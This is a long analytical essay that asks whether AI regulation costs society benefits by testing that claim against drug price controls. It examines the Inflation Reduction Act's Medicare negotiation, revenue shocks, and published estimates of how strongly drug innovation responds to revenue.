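# Does Regulation Cost Society AI's Benefits? Testing the Claim Against Drug Price Controls

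## The claim that regulation forfeits benefits, and why drug pricing is a test of it

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to prevent harms such as fraud, discrimination, cyberattacks and, in the view of some researchers, the loss of human control over very capable systems. Critics argue that the rules also do harm, because if a law slows AI down, society loses the medicines, safer cars and economic growth that faster progress would have brought. This loss is a forgone benefit, the value lost when a rule prevents or delays a product.

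The argument that regulation forfeits benefits is older than AI. Drug companies, and economists who share their view, have used it for decades against limits on drug prices. These limits are price controls, which restrict what a seller may charge but not what it may sell. Most proposals for AI are safety rules, which require testing, disclosure, safeguards or approval to reduce harm. The two kinds of rule work differently, but the objection to both has the same structure, and for drugs researchers have tried to measure the benefits lost.

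### What critics of AI rules argue

Joshua Levine made the claim in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another. Levine argues that in the short run, the opportunity cost of an AI rule is what the government spends on administering it plus the output that firms lose. In the long run, it is the projects and products that "never materialize" because the rule stifled them, which might include a life-saving therapy or an early-warning system for natural disasters. He grants that some regulation does no such damage. He worries most about regulation of the models themselves, such as Colorado's law, which requires developers to identify and mitigate possible harms in advance.

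Levine's evidence that the long-run cost is large comes from Europe. The seven biggest US technology firms have twenty times the combined market value of the seven biggest in the European Union, and in 2023 venture investment was 165 percent greater in US startups than in EU ones. He considers the EU's approach to regulation a key cause. But Europe differs from the United States in many other ways, and we can't tell from a gap in market value which difference caused it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman shares much of Levine's worry, but in *Regulating AI* he explains the American lead first by capital markets and immigration, and treats European rules as an additional factor.

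Furman's version of the claim is about how regulators should decide. He objects to the precautionary principle, which he describes as delaying AI until someone proves it absolutely safe, and prefers cost-benefit analysis. Under that method, regulators would also have to count the harms of slower AI: more cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery, more car accidents from delayed self-driving cars, pupils without personal digital tutors, and worse climate change for lack of better battery materials. This version is the most worth testing because the analysis could favor either stricter or lighter rules. Furman expects it to favor lighter rules and writes that cost-benefit analysis would yield more net benefit "almost by definition", but that is true only if regulators can estimate both costs and benefits reasonably well.

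A later Cato Institute commentary offers no estimate of the cost of strangling AI, calling it "incalculable". The forecasts it cites for AI's contribution to US output over a decade range from 1 percent to 15 percent. It also includes the argument that AI capabilities will advance whatever Western governments enact, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of strangling them. If progress continues elsewhere, the world still gets most of the products, and the United States loses its lead. Some critics are worried about that loss. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could end the country's lead of six to nine months over China, as Nora Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Evidence about drugs bears on whether regulation prevents cures, which is a separate question from whether a country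 loses its lead.

By September 2026 the claim had reached an official international text. Ministers of the G20 group of large economies, meeting in North Carolina, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments evaluating rules should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" "among other factors". At the same meeting, Elon Musk of SpaceX more bluntly blamed European regulation for harming technological progress, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the governments to set up safety testing, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

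Some people accept the claim and want AI to slow down anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that failing to build the technology "deprives humanity of benefits". The same essay calls for slowing the improvement of AI models, because he thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. For him, then, slowing down means forgoing some benefits, and the open question is how much safety that would gain. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Daniel Castro points out that more capable AI would also give researchers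 better tools for finding vulnerabilities and testing safeguards, so a slowdown could forfeit some safety along with the cures.

### Victims nobody can name

The claim gets its moral force from an asymmetry in who complains. A patient injured by a bad drug can be identified, can sue and may appear on television, but when a patient dies because a good drug was never developed, neither the family nor the doctor knows that anything is missing. Regulators therefore hear about the first kind of error and almost never about the second, which would push them toward too much caution even if they cared equally about both. Daniel J. Mitchell's *The Hidden Impact of Government Delays* starts from the Trump administration's quarrel over AI rules and makes this point in a subtitle: "We don't see how much it costs us." Victims occasionally become visible in hindsight, as with Amodei's father, who died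 of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The asymmetry is real but weaker than it first looks. Patients who would have benefited from a missing product have no lobby, but the company that would have sold it usually has a very good one. The drug industry is among the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington, and heads of AI companies address G20 ministers in person. These companies' interest in revenue only partly matches the public's interest, so they lobby hardest for the products that would have earned them the most. The people saved when a safety rule prevents an accident can't be named either. The only fair way to compare them with the patients who missed out is to estimate how many people are in each group.

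### The same claim about drugs

Tomas Philipson makes this claim about drugs in a 2026 newspaper commentary, *Price controls on medicines are stymieing innovation*. Philipson, a University of Chicago economist and former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is a committed opponent of price controls. He argues that they lower prices now but reduce future innovation, and that the lost treatments would have been worth more than the savings. His argument depends on how companies develop drugs and how they get their money back.

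A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. After laboratory and animal studies, the company tests the drug in people in three clinical phases. Phase 1 uses a small group to find a safe dose, phase 2 perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs of benefit, and phase 3 often thousands to confirm the benefit. According to Philipson, nine candidates fail for every drug that launches, and the process takes over a decade and costs more than $2 billion on average. Cost estimates of that size normally include the money companies lose on failed candidates and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

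A post-approval trial tests a drug already on the market, often for a new disease or an earlier stage of the same one. The cancer drug Keytruda began as a treatment for advanced melanoma and has since gained more than 40 further uses. Philipson and his colleagues found that nearly 60 percent of the improvements to existing cancer drugs between 2000 and 2024 were for treating the disease earlier. A price control can discourage these trials even when the original drug remains profitable, because a company that proves a new use late has fewer years to earn from it.

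A temporary monopoly pays for all this. A patent lasts twenty years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin, so much of the term has passed by the time a drug reaches pharmacies. Until the protection ends, the company can charge insurers and patients far more than the drug costs to make. After that comes generic entry, when other manufacturers start to sell copies, often at a small fraction of the old price, and the original's revenue collapses. This is the usual course for small-molecule drugs, which are made chemically and usually taken as pills. Copies of biologics, which are made from living cells and usually injected or infused, tend to arrive more slowly and cut prices less.

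Because the money comes so late, companies judge a project by its present value, which is what its future payments are worth today. At a hypothetical discount rate of 10 percent a year, $1 billion received in ten years is worth about $386 million now, and $1 billion received in twenty years is worth about $149 million. The timing of a price control therefore matters a great deal, because a control that starts a decade after launch takes revenue that the company had already discounted heavily when it decided whether to start the project.

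Most of the evidence comes from two pieces of US legislation. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled Americans, negotiate prices for some drugs. It also penalizes price rises above inflation, caps patients' costs, and gives biologics four more years than small-molecule drugs before negotiated prices apply. H.R. 3, a 2019 bill that passed the House but not the Senate, would have cut prices far more by tying them to what other rich countries pay. It is now useful mainly because several groups forecast the effects of such a large cut. A current proposal called "most favored nation" pricing would likewise cap US prices at the lower rates in other countries.

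Philipson writes that the 2022 law has made companies halt more than 55 research programs. That count can mislead, because companies abandon research programs every year, most of them for scientific reasons. Measuring the law's effect requires estimating how many of these programs companies would have halted without it. If they would have halted all but five anyway, the law caused only five of the halts.

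### Why drugs make a usable test

New drugs are unusually easy to count because the FDA must approve each one. In recent years it has approved roughly fifty a year. Public registries also list human trials, so researchers can see a decline in research years before it reduces approvals. Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI products. Trials also measure what a drug does for patients, which gives a starting point for estimating its value.

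Drug revenue has also changed for reasons unrelated to science. This matters because research and revenue normally rise together, and the cause could run either way, since a promising discovery attracts research money and raises expected sales at the same time. When a population ages, or when a government extends insurance to cover prescriptions, the market for some drugs grows without any change in scientific knowledge. If research then shifts toward those drugs, the larger market probably caused the shift.

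Finally, government economists, academics and analysts with industry funding published advance estimates of how many drugs the 2022 law would prevent. Companies have now lived under the law for more than four years. That is too short to count missing approvals, because drugs take so long to develop, but it is long enough to look at clinical trials.

Politicians already compare AI regulation to drug regulation, but they usually mean safety approval rather than price controls. In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, ruled out formal licensing of the technology, which PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) calls an "FDA for AI", a phrase now common in the debate. Evidence on drug prices tests only the claim that regulation forfeits benefits by reducing revenue, and an AI rule may have most of its effects, good or bad, in other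 ways.

### Four numbers

The argument that a price control costs society new products comes down to one multiplication:

$$\text{forgone benefit} = \text{revenue shock} \times \text{elasticity of innovation} \times \text{products expected} \times \text{value of each}$$

The revenue shock is the percentage by which a rule reduces the revenue firms expect. Suppose a country that accounts for half of the world's drug sales cuts its drug prices by 20 percent. Companies develop drugs for the whole world, so if sales volumes stay the same, their worldwide revenue falls by 10 percent. A headline price cut is nearly always larger than the revenue shock for this reason.

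The elasticity of innovation is the percentage change in research or new products that follows a one percent change in revenue. If it is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in revenue means 5 percent fewer new drugs. The elasticity depends on how many projects are barely worth doing. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of producing a drug whose future revenue has a present value of $1.2 billion. Its expected revenue is $120 million, so the company goes ahead. If revenue falls 20 percent, the expected revenue is only $96 million, and the company drops the project. For a similar project with a 15 percent chance of success, expected revenue falls from $180 million to $144 million, and the company still goes ahead. If most projects resemble the second one, even a large fall in revenue has little effect on innovation.

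The number of products expected is the number that would appear without the regulation. If that is 200 new drugs over the next decade, a 5 percent reduction means ten fewer drugs.

The last factor is the value of each missing drug, in health or in money. If each is worth an invented $5 billion, the lost benefit from the ten drugs is $50 billion. The average value of all drugs may be the wrong number, because the missing ones are the projects that were barely worth doing for the companies. Some would have been minor variants of existing pills, but others might have been cures for diseases with few or poor patients.

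Multiplying the elasticity by the revenue cut works for small cuts but overstates the loss from large ones. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 50 percent revenue cut would remove 75 percent of new drugs by the formula above. If the elasticity stays constant throughout the cut, the loss is $1 - 0.5^{1.5}$, or about 65 percent.

Each link can fail separately. Companies may recover part of the lost revenue through higher launch prices, which shrinks the shock. Research may be limited by a lack of good ideas rather than money, in which case the elasticity is low. The number of drugs expected from the lost research may be too high, and those drugs may offer little benefit. Because the four factors are multiplied together, the whole loss is close to zero if any one of them is, and overstating all four by 50% makes the estimate about five times too large.

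Philipson and his colleagues estimate that most-favored-nation pricing in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, could cut research spending roughly in half and prevent roughly 500 drugs and follow-on improvements over a decade. The spending estimate is the product of the revenue loss and the elasticity, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the loss is large or the elasticity is high. If the number of products falls in proportion to spending, losing 500 implies that about 1,000 would have appeared over the decade without the policy. At its recent pace, the FDA would approve only about half that many new drugs, so a good part of the 500 must be new uses for existing drugs, whose value may be quite different.

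Even an accurate estimate of the benefits a rule forgoes has to be weighed against the benefits it brings. If the hypothetical price control prevents the development of drugs worth $50 billion but also lets patients afford medicines they used to go without, it is worth having if their health gains are worth $60 billion, but not if they are worth $20 billion. The money buyers save on drugs they would have bought anyway should be counted separately, because drug companies lose the same amount. For a safety rule, the benefit is the harm it prevents.

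## How much revenue drug price rules take away

The revenue shock, the first factor in the multiplication, is hard to estimate even for a law already in force. Estimates of how much the Inflation Reduction Act cut the prices of the first ten negotiated drugs range from 9 to 63 percent, depending on the baseline. Other parts of the law increase companies' sales.

### Which drugs Medicare negotiates

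Medicare covers drugs in two main ways. Part D pays for prescriptions patients fill at a pharmacy, through private insurance plans that the government subsidizes. Part B pays for drugs that doctors administer, such as infusions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, picks drugs for price negotiation from those that cost the program most.

*Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, lists the conditions a drug must meet to be selected for negotiation. It must have no generic or biosimilar (a near-copy of a biologic) on the market, and Medicare must spend more than about $200 million a year on it. At least seven years must have passed since FDA approval for a small-molecule drug, or eleven for a biologic. The new price takes effect about two years after selection, so companies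 sell a pill for roughly nine years and a biologic for thirteen before Medicare's price applies. For example, a pill approved in January 2019 could enter the round that CMS opened in early 2026, with a price starting in January 2028.

CMS has selected 40 drugs for negotiation in three rounds, and from 2027 it will add up to 20 a year. Those 40 accounted for 36 percent of Medicare's drug spending in 2024, before rebates. The law exempts drugs that treat only rare diseases and, until 2028, the main products of small companies. Congress widened the rare-disease exemption in 2025, a change that forecasts made in 2022 do not include. The wider exemption postponed negotiation of Keytruda, on which Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion in 2023.

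The law caps the price of each selected drug at the lower of two amounts, the average price Medicare already pays after rebates or a fixed share of what wholesalers pay for non-federal customers. That share is 75 percent for a small-molecule drug less than 12 years past approval, 65 percent between 12 and 16 years, and 40 percent after that. A biologic enters at 13 years, so it starts at 65 percent. CMS bases its opening offer on the price of alternative treatments, then adjusts it for how well the drug works and whether the company has recouped its research costs. A company that refuses the price faces a tax unless it withdraws its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid. Some bargaining takes place, and in the third round CMS accepted the company's revised counteroffer for five of the 13 drugs.

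### How far prices really fell

Medicare's negotiated prices for the first ten drugs took effect in January 2026 and average 63 percent below 2023 list prices, according to *Medicare Drug Price Negotiations Yield Uneven Out-of-Pocket Savings* (McCormick 2026). But companies never collected the full list price, because they pay insurers large rebates in return for covering their drugs. CMS put the cut at 22 percent of what Part D plans were paying after rebates.

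Even that may be too high. *Spending Impact of the First 10 Drugs Selected* (2026) modeled Medicare's 2026 spending on the ten drugs with and without negotiation, allowing for generics and biosimilars that were about to arrive anyway. It estimated that negotiation lowers Part D spending on the drugs from $26.2 billion to $23.8 billion, or 9 percent. CMS had applied the new prices to purchases made in 2023, before some of that competition existed. A forecast of lost innovation should use the 9 percent figure, because a company cares about the difference between its revenue with and without the law.

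Later rounds made larger cuts. CMS estimates net savings of 44 percent on the 15 drugs whose prices change in 2027, including the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. For the third round, CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* reports that the new prices are 45 percent, or $9.2 billion, below Medicare's net spending in 2025. The cut is 33 percent, or $5.5 billion, after counting the discounts that companies already pay under another part of the law. Companies stop paying those discounts on a drug once its negotiated price applies, so $3.7 billion of the apparent loss is money they were already giving up.

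The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, had expected a larger cut. It projected that negotiation would lower the selected drugs' net prices by roughly half on average, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Medicare Price Negotiation Will Disrupt Rebating In Part D*.

Robinson reports in *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs* that Gilead expects the 2028 price of its HIV pill Biktarvy to cut the drug's sales by about $1.5 billion, yet projects higher revenue from its HIV drugs as a whole than in 2027. The $1.5 billion is a loss compared with what Gilead would have sold without negotiation, so checking only whether the company's sales are rising would miss it.

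### Inflation rebates and higher launch prices

The law also makes a company pay Medicare a rebate when it raises a drug's price faster than inflation. Raising prices every year used to be normal, so this rule reduces revenue from drugs already on the market. For new drugs, a company can recover some of the lost revenue by setting a higher launch price.

Suppose a company would have launched a drug at $100 a month and raised the price 6 percent a year, with inflation at 2 percent. After eight years, the price would have reached about $159. If the company raised the price only in line with inflation, it would reach $117. But if the company launched at $115 and sold the same quantity each year, then at a discount rate of 10 percent its revenue over the first nine years would have the same present value as under the original plan, because earlier revenue is discounted less. Insurers might not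 accept the higher starting price, and a company that could easily get $115 would probably have charged it already.

CBO's *Additional Information About Prescription Drug Legislation* (2022), a letter written shortly before the law passed, projected that launch prices would rise for this reason. The agency expected negotiation to matter less because it comes so many years after launch. It expected the extra cost to fall mostly on Medicaid, since companies can adjust the rebates they pay insurers in Part D and the commercial market, where a higher launch price therefore changes less. The bill CBO analyzed also charged inflation rebates on commercial sales, but the final law dropped that provision, so the incentive to set a high launch price is probably weaker than the letter implied.

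### The cap on patients' costs

Since 2025, the law has capped what a Part D patient pays for drugs each year, at $2,000 in 2025 and $2,100 in 2026. Under the standard 2026 plan, a patient pays the first $615 and a quarter of further costs, reaching the cap once the year's drugs have cost about $6,550. The patient pays nothing for drugs for the rest of the year.

This raises companies' sales. Some patients who would have left an expensive prescription at the pharmacy now collect it, and a patient above the cap has no financial reason to choose a cheaper alternative. *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, cites early evidence suggesting that patients were more sensitive to cost than forecasters had believed. Companies don't keep all of the gain, because above the cap they must cover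 20 percent of the cost of brand-name drugs. The insurance plan pays 60 percent and the government pays the remaining 20 percent.

The law reduces revenue from expensive older drugs but increases sales to patients with high drug bills. A company with a costly new cancer pill could gain more revenue than it loses for most of a decade.

### CBO's estimate and its reversal

In September 2022, CBO estimated that negotiation, inflation rebates and the redesign of Part D, which includes the cap, would together reduce federal deficits by $129 billion between 2022 and 2031. By CRFB's breakdown, negotiation would save $96 billion, rebates would save $63 billion, and the redesign would cost $30 billion. Most of the savings were to come at the end of the period. CBO expected negotiation to save $25 billion in 2031 alone.

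In February 2026 CBO sharply raised its projections of Part D spending. In a letter that July explaining the change, CBO wrote that it now expects the three provisions to increase deficits over the same years. Negotiation and rebates have saved less than it estimated, and the redesign has cost significantly more because people have used more drugs. Axios (2024) had already reported in October 2024 that CBO expected the redesign to cost $10 billion to $20 billion more in 2025 than first projected.

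CBO has not produced a new total for the law. CRFB guesses that the redesign will cost $200 billion to $300 billion through 2031, while the other two provisions will save $100 billion to $200 billion. The cost range depends on how CRFB interpreted CBO's description of the redesign as the "leading driver" of higher bids from insurance plans. CRFB took this to mean 50 to 80 percent of the increase, which is reasonable, but the range could easily be wrong by $100 billion.

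In the House Ways and Means Committee's *CBO Confirms Democrats’ Inflation Expansion Act Raised Costs for Seniors & Taxpayers* (2026), Republican committee chairmen went much further and blamed the law for a $700 billion rise in projected Part D spending over a decade. That figure is the rise from all causes, including general inflation and the spread of new obesity drugs. The committees also disagree about what spending would have been without the law. Ways and Means puts Part D spending per enrollee at $3,500, up from the $3,200 expected before the law, while the House Budget Committee's *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React* (2026) gives $3,500 for both.

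### Why federal spending is a poor guide to revenue

Some of the money the law costs the government reaches drug companies, but a large part only changes who pays.

Patients' premiums used to cover 25.5 percent of Part D's benefit costs. The law limits premium growth to 6 percent a year, so when costs rise faster, the government pays nearly all of the excess. The government's share, once 74.5 percent, had passed 83 percent by 2025, according to MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. That increases federal spending on these benefits by 11 percent even if drug companies' sales stay the same. CRFB, citing MedPAC, estimates that the premium limit will cost roughly $20 billion in 2026 alone, while CBO had expected it to cost about $40 billion from 2024 through 2031.

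Insurance plans' bids are misleading in a similar way. The average bid, the amount a plan asks to be paid to cover one person, rose nearly 180 percent in 2025 and another 33 percent in 2026. MedPAC estimates that most of the 2025 increase came from a change in financing. The government used to reimburse plans for 80 percent of the costs of the most expensive patients, but plans now bear much more of those costs and include them in their bids.

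| Part of the law | Companies' revenue | Federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated prices | Falls, from about year 9 or 13 | Falls |
| Inflation rebates | Falls on existing drugs, partly recovered through launch prices on new ones | Falls in Medicare, may rise in Medicaid |
| Cap on patients' costs | Rises, because patients use more drugs | Rises |
| Companies' discounts above the cap | Falls | Falls |
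| Limit on premium growth | Hardly changes | Rises |

Only the additional drug use clearly brings in revenue for companies, and some of that revenue goes to makers of generics. Even so, the law takes away less revenue on net than negotiation and rebates would alone. How much less depends on how much of the extra spending pays for more prescriptions rather than a larger government share of the cost, which CBO's deficit figures don't show.

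### What the years after negotiation are worth

The size of the loss also depends on how much of a drug's revenue arrives after the negotiated price takes effect. *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* (Vogel, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) examines 153 drugs that would have qualified for negotiation at some point between 2012 and 2022. It adds up each drug's revenue after rebates over its first 13 years, discounted at 10.5 percent a year.

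| Median present value of revenue | Small-molecule drugs | Biologics |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, years 1 to 9 | $4.1 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Worldwide, years 1 to 13 | $5.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| United States, years 1 to 9 | $2.4 billion | $4.3 billion |
| United States, years 1 to 13 | $3.4 billion | $6.1 billion |

Years 10 to 13 supply 27 percent of the 13-year value for small-molecule drugs and 33 percent for biologics, but a Medicare price affects only part of that. For the median small-molecule drug, the four years are worth about $1 billion in the United States. If Medicare accounts for half of those sales and pays 40 percent less, the company loses $200 million, which is under 4 percent of the drug's $5.5 billion in worldwide revenue. The loss would be higher if the drug went on selling without generic competition after year 13, or if private insurers used Medicare's published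 price to demand the same. Even if both happened, it would be far below 40 percent.

The drug industry and the Trump administration want small-molecule drugs to have the same 13-year exemption as biologics, arguing that the law steers companies away from pills. In Vogel and colleagues' figures, biologics already earn more than twice as much as small-molecule drugs by year nine, so the longer exemption goes to the more lucrative group. That doesn't refute the industry's argument, because the four extra years still make biologics more attractive relative to pills than they were before 2022.

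All of this assumes that companies expect the law to last. In November 2026, after repeated industry challenges in court, CMS wrote the negotiation program into its permanent regulations (Kansteiner 2026, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*). A company that expected repeal now has some reason to lower its revenue forecast.

### H.R. 3 and the most-favored-nation agreements

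H.R. 3, the 2019 House bill, would have taken far more than the 2022 law. It capped the prices of selected drugs at 120 percent of the average in six other rich countries and offered the capped price to private insurers as well as Medicare. It also had no seven- or eleven-year wait, so a cap could have applied to an expensive drug soon after launch, when discounting has hardly reduced the value of its sales. CBO's 2019 analysis considered a revenue loss to companies of $500 billion to $1 trillion over ten years. CBO expected negotiation under the 2022 law to save the government $96 billion. The first figure counts companies' revenue and the second counts federal savings, but that difference can't explain a gap this large.

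By August 31, 2026, 26 companies had signed most-favored-nation agreements, promising to charge Medicaid the prices that other rich countries pay, as Semuels (2026) reports in *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices*. In return, they receive relief from tariffs on medicines. Nobody outside the negotiations can calculate the percentage cut, because both the agreements and the prices Medicaid pays are secret. The best available estimate, from a research letter in *JAMA*, is that the first 17 agreements would save Medicaid $8.6 billion a year.

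Matching foreign prices in Medicaid would reduce drug companies' revenue less than the gap between American and foreign prices suggests. Americans pay three to four times as much as people abroad for the same drugs, by one 2024 estimate, but Medicaid was already getting a rebate of at least 23.1 percent on most brand-name drugs, and often more, so it was paying much less than other American buyers. Thomas Hwang, who worked on the *JAMA* estimate, calls the long-term savings "likely illusory" because companies tend to respond by raising prices in the countries used for comparison. Britain has already agreed to pay more for some drugs.

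The agreements may raise the revenue that some companies expect, compared with the Medicare price cuts that they replace. Several companies have suggested to investors that signing spares them from cutting prices in Medicare, a much bigger program. *A hidden tradeoff in Trump's MFN drug deals* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports an estimate by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, that the agreements could eliminate nearly 80 percent of projected Medicare savings.

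Philipson's warning that most-favored-nation pricing could halve research spending concerns a rule that would cover both Medicare and Medicaid. That policy is much harsher than the 26 agreements that share its name, so using the warning to predict their effect would assume too large a loss of revenue. For the 2022 law, too, the choice of revenue figure can matter as much as any later step. Entering the first ten drugs' 22 percent instead of the correct 9 percent would more than double the predicted number of missing drugs, with every other number unchanged.

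## How strongly drug research responds to revenue

Published estimates of the elasticity of innovation with respect to revenue run from 0.03 to about 6. At 0.03, companies could lose half their revenue and still produce nearly as many new drugs, while at 6, a 10 percent loss would eliminate almost half of them. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. "Revenue" can mean worldwide sales or only the number of people at the ages that use a drug, and "innovation" can mean an approved drug or a trial that will probably fail. Converting the estimates to a common basis removes much of the disagreement, though some of the conversions are less reliable than the estimates.

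### How a company decides what to spend

Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a review for the Schaeffer Center at the University of Southern California, start from a simple model that the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1969. A company spends an amount $I$ on research now. Its chance of success, $p(I)$, rises with spending, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If the project succeeds, the drug earns a profit $\pi$ later, which the company discounts at the rate $r$. Raising and spending the money costs $\varphi(I)$. The company gains most when

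$$\frac{p'(I)\,\pi}{1+r} = \varphi'(I)$$

The left side is the increase in the chance of success from the last dollar of research, multiplied by the discounted profit. The right side is the cost of that dollar. If the company expects less profit, the left side shrinks and the last dollars are no longer worth spending.

Suppose a successful drug brings a discounted profit of $1 billion, and the chance of success rises with the square root of research spending, from 5 percent at $25 million to 10 percent at $100 million. The company does best by spending $25 million. If the profit from a success falls by 10 percent, it spends about $20 million and its chance of success falls to 4.5 percent. Spending falls by 19 percent and the expected number of drugs by 10 percent, so a researcher would report an elasticity of about 2 when measuring spending but 1 when measuring drugs. If extra spending were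 less productive, so that the chance of success rose only with the fifth root of spending, the elasticity for drugs would be 0.25.

Current profits also matter because money from investors usually costs a company more than its own cash. Suppose the company in the example has little cash and must pay $1.20 for each dollar it raises. It would then stop spending at about $17 million, although the drug's prospects haven't changed. A price control on existing drugs can therefore reduce research on new drugs that the control will never cover. Most policies change current and expected revenue together, and most studies can't separate the two effects.

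### Why simple comparisons mislead

One way to estimate the elasticity is to compare disease areas. Those with higher revenue get more new drugs, but a scientific breakthrough can raise both, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference revenue caused.

Studies of this kind have found elasticities of around 0.5. Civan and Maloney found that a 1 percent higher expected US price was associated with 0.5 percent more drugs in development. Their result also depends on comparing prices between diseases, and the price of a week of antibiotics is hard to compare with the price of a drug people take for life.

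Another approach follows the whole industry over time. Giaccotto, Santerre and Vernon (2005) found that when drug prices rose 1 percent, research spending rose 0.58 percent. But the price changes affected every company, so there is no comparison group. If laboratory methods improved in the same years that demand grew, researchers using this approach would attribute the whole increase in research to higher revenue. Adding more years of data would bring in decades when testing rules, tax breaks and science were very different.

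A natural experiment, an event that changes revenue for some drugs more than others for reasons unrelated to the science, avoids part of this problem. Researchers can compare each class of drugs with its own past, which controls for lasting differences in how hard the diseases are to treat, and with other classes in the same years, which controls for industry-wide trends. The method still fails if a class has a scientific breakthrough just as its market grows.

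### Aging populations

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) uses the baby boom as a natural experiment. As the boomers aged, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, and no drug company had any influence on that. Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys from 1996 to 1998 to measure the share of income that people of each age spent on each category. Holding those shares fixed, they calculated how changes in population and income would have altered each market between 1970 and 2000. They call the result potential market size. Because the shares are fixed, a new drug that attracts many patients does not increase the measured size of its own market.

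When potential market size rose by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by 3.8 percent. For new molecular entities, drugs whose active ingredient is new to the American market, the estimate was 3.5 percent, or 5.8 percent using market size five years ahead. A response to future market size makes sense, because companies can foresee an aging population. Without antibiotics, the estimates for both non-generics and new molecular entities are no longer statistically significant.

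Few economists would believe that a 1 percent fall in revenue removes 4 to 6 percent of new drugs. Potential market size is not revenue, however. Acemoglu and Linn compared it with data on the drugs that patients actually used between 1980 and 2000 and found that actual use rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent rise in potential size. Dividing by that factor converts the estimates:

$$\frac{3.8}{4.06} \approx 0.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{5.8}{4.06} \approx 1.4$$

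Filson and colleagues report the converted range as 1 to 1.5. The factor of 4 is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.6, and it is larger than one would expect, since 1 percent more people at the ages that use a drug should lead to about 1 percent more use. Acemoglu and Linn suggest that use per person may have risen partly because these categories gained more and better drugs. If so, the new drugs caused some of the market growth, and dividing by 4 makes the elasticity too low.

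A bigger problem for forecasts is that the method measures how research is divided among disease areas, which can change while the total stays the same. Suppose two disease areas each get ten new drugs. The market for the first grows by 10 percent, and companies respond by moving one project there from the second. The first now gets eleven drugs and the second nine, a gain of 10 percent and a loss of 10 percent, so the comparison yields an elasticity of 2 even though the total is still twenty. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge this problem in a footnote. When they stopped removing industry-wide trends, their estimate fell from 3.8 to 0.22 for non-generics and from 3.5 to 0.41 for new molecular entities. They add that other things also changed over those decades, so these lower figures aren't reliable estimates of the total effect either. All the natural experiments that compare drug classes share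 this weakness. A law that takes revenue mainly from drugs for older people will shift some research to other areas, and the comparison will count that shift as part of the law's effect even though those projects are not lost.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, applied a similar idea on a wider scale, using 1997 to 2007 sales data from 14 countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Brazil. They counted new chemical entities in each disease class and used population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income to isolate the growth in sales that new drugs did not cause. They measured revenue as a drug's discounted sales over about twenty years, which is close to what a company would consider when planning research.

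Their estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.03 to 0.32. Assuming the same elasticity for every disease gave 0.10, while letting it differ between disease classes gave an average of 0.23. Other researchers usually cite the 0.23 figure, which was kept in the version published in 2015. At that elasticity, one more drug requires about $2.5 billion in additional lifetime revenue, or roughly $200 million a year for twenty years. They checked this against accounting estimates. Development cost $800 million to $1 billion per drug in the studies available to them, and people in the industry told them that manufacturing, distribution and marketing take about half of revenue. A company would therefore need $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even, so $2.5 billion is plausible.

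Dubois and colleagues give several reasons for an elasticity well below 1. Drugs for the same disease compete, so each additional one lowers prices and earns less. Several companies may chase the same idea. The easiest discoveries may also have been made already, so the same money buys fewer drugs than it used to. They object that Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4 would mean each additional drug is cheaper to find than the last, which hardly fits the drug industry. This objection applies much less to the converted figure of about 1.

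The main weakness of their study is the revenue data. They observed only eleven years of sales, so for each drug they had to estimate between nine and nineteen years of a twenty-year life from the average pattern for its class. Filson and colleagues warn that nonrandom errors in those estimates could bias the elasticity toward zero.

### Worldwide revenue and American revenue

The 0.23 elasticity measures how drug research responds to worldwide revenue, about 40 percent of which came from the United States. Filson and colleagues convert it to an elasticity of 0.23 to 0.58 for American revenue. They get the upper figure by dividing 0.23 by 0.4, which assumes that revenue from other countries has no effect on research.

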